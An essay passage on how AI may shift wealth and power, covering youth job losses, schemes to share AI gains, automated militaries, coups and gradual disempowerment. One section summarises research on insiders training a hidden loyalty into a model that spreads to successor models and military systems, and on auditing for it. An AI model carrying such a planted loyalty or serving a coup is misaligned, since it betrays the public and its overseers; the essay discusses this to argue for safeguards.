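The clearest signs of harm are among people starting their careers. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published a study of payroll records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Massenkoff and McCrory also found tentative evidence that employers were hiring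 fewer young people for exposed jobs. Higher interest rates and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic may explain some of this, though the Stanford researchers tried to control for anything that affected a whole company at once.

If the young lose their jobs first, Moravec's plan to retire older people first has the order wrong. It would retire a 63-year-old with a secure job long before a 23-year-old who can't find a first one. Paying people who lose work, whatever their age, would fit the evidence better.

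### Ways of sharing the gains

Moravec's plan relies on a national government that can tax the owners of machines. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors suggested a contract instead. An AI company would promise to give away part of any enormous future profit, and would do so while the promise still costs it nothing. In their example schedule, the company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%.

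If world output is $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe $209 billion under the clause, or about $26 for each person on Earth. With a profit of $20 trillion, it would owe about $6.8 trillion, or $850 each. The clause therefore gives each person little until one company is extremely rich, and by then that company might be hard to sue. A company could also put its earnings into more computers and report little profit.

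Public wealth funds collect earlier. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed taxing large American companies 2.5% of their value each year, payable in shares, along with a similar tax on land. If a public fund kept all the shares, it would own about 40% of each company after 20 years and half after just over 27. The government could collect the tax even if the companies paid no wages and reported no profits. The tax would also make the government a large owner of the companies it regulates, with a financial interest in letting them grow.

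A tax on computing is easier to administer, because chips can be counted and few companies own them. In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from the use of AI models. If the industry sold $200 billion worth of AI a year, that would raise $6 billion, or about $18 per American. Such a tax is a reasonable start but would have to be far larger to replace wages. It would also raise the price of useful services, and companies could move some of the computing abroad.

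| Scheme | Who pays | When | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension from birth | Companies, through national taxes | As each age group retires | One country's residents |
| Windfall clause | Companies that signed it | After extreme profits | Potentially everyone in the world |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers or companies, in money or shares | From the start, with returns later | Citizens of the country or state |
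| Tax on capital | Owners of machines, shares or land | Every year | Whoever the government chooses |
| Tax on computing | AI companies and their customers | Whenever people use the models | Whoever the government chooses |

Only the windfall clause reaches beyond borders without a treaty. A country with no AI companies could tax its own citizens' use of foreign models, but most of the profit would go elsewhere. This is a serious gap in Hibbard's plan, because machines could put garment workers in Bangladesh out of work while the machines' owners paid tax in California.

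The companies now propose several of these schemes. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact*, published in October 2025, lists policies by severity of disruption, including grants for training workers if it is mild, taxes on computing if it is moderate, and national wealth funds with stakes in AI if it is severe. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, from April 2026, proposes a public wealth fund with a stake for every citizen, a tax system that relies more on capital, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. Neither paper commits its company to a formula like O'Keefe's, so a future government would still have to make the companies pay.

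Altman wrote in February 2025 that the balance of power between capital and labour could "easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. In *The Gentle Singularity* that June, he expected whole classes of jobs to disappear but thought people would probably not adopt a new social contract all at once, and that small changes over decades would add up to something big. Most welfare states developed gradually, in countries whose workers could strike and whose armies needed recruits. Later reforms would be harder to win if people lost that leverage along the way.

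### Small shares of enormous wealth

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, looked for principles of sharing that people with different politics could accept. They asked how superintelligence should change whatever view someone already holds about equality, without trying to settle how much equality is right. They reached three conclusions about who should get what.

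Everybody exposed to the risk from AI should get some of the benefit. The paper's example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If an AI project in another country could kill her, fairness requires that she gain something if it succeeds. Nobody can compensate her after a disaster, so the compensation has to come from the successes. This is a much better argument for international sharing than an appeal to charity, and it doesn't require her country to have any bargaining power.

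They call their second principle "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematician's symbol for a very small quantity. When wealth is vast, a tiny share of it can satisfy many needs completely. They imagine an economy in which 5% of world output would give every human $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people that costs $304 trillion, so world output would have to be about $6,000 trillion, 50 to 75 times its level in 2017. Reaching that level takes about six doublings, or two centuries at the recent rate of one doubling in output per person every 35 years or so. But the economist Robin Hanson thinks an economy run by machine minds might double every year or even every month.

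In such a world it would matter little whether a rich state gave 0.1%, 1% or 10% of its output to others, as long as it gave something. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want to minimize the chance that nothing is given. They suggest involving many powerful actors with different values, or making sure that any single dominant one is at least slightly generous. The principle works well for food and medicine, but less well for things that stay scarce however rich the world becomes, such as land by the sea or the final say over a law.

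The paper's last principle is continuity, or avoiding sudden changes in who has wealth and power. Continuity lets people agree to insure one another now, while nobody knows who will own the first superintelligence. They have reason to do so because most people would rather have a secure income than a small chance of owning a galaxy. Most would also prefer guaranteed control over their own lives to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. But continuity also protects today's inequalities, so the girl in Azerbaijan would be better off with less of it.

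Governments may not want to spend money on a future that experts still dispute. In *Beneficial Precaution*, the legal scholar Rubin (2020) recommends measures that would help if the singularity came and would do good, or little harm, if it didn't. He compares them to climate change measures such as trains and better buildings, which would have been worth having even if the skeptics had been right. For the singularity, he proposes retraining unemployed people for service jobs, spending more on the arts, and having schools prepare children for leisure as well as work.

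Such measures are easy to support but limited for the same reason. Retraining as a waiter or carer helps only until machines do those jobs too, and an arts grant does not replace an income. The education proposal is better because it addresses the idleness that Hibbard feared. But Rubin himself thinks mass unemployment and inequality would seem certain to destroy democracy, and classes on how to use leisure would not prevent that. His test could also usefully apply to political safeguards, since independent courts and soldiers who know when to disobey are worth having whether or not a singularity comes.

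### Armies that cannot refuse

Rulers have needed people to fight for them as well as to work and pay taxes. Hibbard warned in 2008 that intelligent weapons would change this. He cited Future Combat Systems, an American project to automate and network the battlefield at an estimated cost of $127 billion. He called for a public debate and for treaties like those against chemical and biological weapons. The Pentagon canceled the project in 2009, but armies have continued to automate. Treaties would be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a human-piloted drone into an autonomous one.

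Soldiers have sometimes stopped a seizure of power by refusing to act. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the government jailed him and used other units.

Machines could make a coup easier partly because fewer separate decisions to obey are needed. Suppose that a coup needs ten commanders, and that each is 80% likely to obey. If they decide independently, all ten obey only about 11% of the time. If one person instead controls a single system that runs all ten units and is 80% likely to obey, all ten units obey 80% of the time. Real commanders don't decide independently, because they watch one another, and a few early refusals can either spread or frighten the rest into obeying. Even so, machines that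 share the same software are likely to act more uniformly than any officer corps.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group take over. A head of state could have military and government AI systems built to be loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI laboratory could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to models it helps build and reach the army through ordinary purchases. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons and hack opponents. The systems would do work that now takes thousands of officials, who might object.

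They propose that AI systems refuse to help with coups no matter who gives the order, that outside experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest systems so that none has an overwhelming advantage. Checks for hidden loyalties work best with full access to the model, as did the search for the planted objective in the earlier auditing experiment. An army that won't show its models to outsiders would need its own inspectors who don't answer to the person they might need to stop.

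The politically easy wars that Hibbard lists as a threat would also weaken the public's political power. Governments have had to answer to the families of dead soldiers. A government that loses only machines in a war doesn't face that pressure, though people on the other side may still die.

### When nobody needs the public

Power could also shift without a coup. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. AI could gradually replace people in each of these roles through decisions that are sensible individually. Companies that refused to automate would lose business, and states would fall behind their rivals. People might keep their formal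 rights but lose their influence, even if every AI system did as it was told.

Each loss makes the others more likely. If companies earn more from machines, they have more money to lobby for rules that favor machines, and a state that collects most of its taxes from those companies has reason to adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually become irreversible.

Even if nobody earned wages, companies could still have customers, because the owners of machines could trade with one another. An economy can keep growing by building data centers, weapons and rockets for a few thousand rich people. It would need other customers only if the owners wanted something those customers had.

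Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine explain the motive differently in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by comparing AI with oil. A government that depends on taxes from a productive population has reason to build schools and hospitals and protect property, because this increases its revenue, while one that depends on oil can get rich and still neglect its people. They argue that if AI produced most of the income, every state would be tempted to do the same. They want to spread AI that makes individual people more productive and to strengthen democratic institutions before the temptation becomes too strong. Spreading such AI delays the problem more than it solves it, since a person with an AI assistant is useful only as long as they add something to what the assistant can do alone.

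People would lose political power if machines did most of the work, because a general strike would halt less output. Suppose that a ruler would gain 2% of a year's output by canceling an election, and that the public threatens to stop work. If the strike halts 60% of output, it costs the ruler more than the gain after about 12 days, and strikers with a month's savings can hold out that long. If machines have taken over so much work that the strike halts only 5%, it has to last 146 days, and the strikers' savings run out first.

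The power of a strike depends on how much output stops when people stay home, which may be much more than their share of wages. If a few thousand technicians kept the power stations running, they could still bring down the whole economy by striking. But only the technicians would have this power, not the wider public, and a ruler who expected trouble would automate their jobs first. Universal payments might even reverse the threat, because a state that supplies everyone's income can cut off the strikers.

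### People who kept their rights without leverage

Rights do not always depend on economic usefulness. Many people already have them without being able to stop the economy by striking. Retired people produce little, yet governments are usually afraid to cut their pensions. Disabled American children had no economic power when they won a right to schooling in the 1970s.

But retired people vote in large numbers, and working relatives would otherwise have to support many of them. The judges who helped the children, and the police who would have enforced the rulings, belonged to a society in which most adults needed one another's work. These cases show that a society of workers may protect people who don't work, but they are much weaker evidence about a society in which nobody's work matters, since no such society has existed.

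Work gives people power only if they are hard to replace and able to organize. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and make up the great majority of the population, but they can't vote and have few means of protest. The state can deport them, and employers can replace them.

Oil states are the closest available test of Drago and Laine's argument. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Many oil states were autocracies before they found oil, so comparisons between countries may exaggerate its effect.

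Norway was already a stable democracy with universal suffrage when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. It saved much of the revenue in a public fund and remained democratic. Kuwait also has large oil revenues and pays its citizens generously. For decades it had the most assertive parliament in the Gulf, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

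Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they are in place before it arrives. This is encouraging but far from a full test, because Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Kuwait's rulers also need human police and soldiers. A state with automated industry and weapons would depend on its people less than any oil state has.

### Safeguards before and after

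Sharing income gets easier as the economy grows. If American output rose tenfold, paying everybody today's average Social Security benefit would take only about 2.5% of it. That is a reason to expect even fairly selfish owners to be somewhat generous later, much as Bostrom and colleagues hope. Growth doesn't justify postponing the political safeguards, though, because people's power to demand them shrinks as their work loses value.

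Control over armed force matters most, because constitutions, votes and shares all depend on someone who will enforce them. Once a ruler has an army that obeys only him, the public has little left to bargain with. Rules on who commands military AI, with several institutions able to refuse, would therefore have to exist before such systems could replace soldiers. The next priorities are access to strong AI for courts, legislatures and opposition parties, and taxes or shares that already supply a real part of people's income, since rights are easier to defend when people already exercise them.

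Votes could then keep their power for a long time, as they have in Norway. Politicians need voters to win elections whether or not the economy needs those voters' labour, and rival parties have reason to expose each other's cheating. The danger is that elections continue but decide less, because persuasive machines shape opinion and officials depend on systems that only a few companies understand.

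Alaska's voters created a permanent fund from oil revenue by constitutional amendment in 1976, and the state has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The amendment protects the fund's principal but doesn't guarantee the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help balance the budget, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that he could. A constitutional guarantee of income would have to cover the payment itself, and a future majority could still amend it.

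If ownership is dispersed, millions of people would notice at once if someone took their property. But they can also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Prices were rising so fast that many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. Shares that people can't sell or borrow against would avoid this, but then a poor family couldn't use them in an emergency. Small shareholders also rarely control anything, since fund managers usually cast their votes. They would receive dividends as long as the companies and the courts chose to honor their claims.
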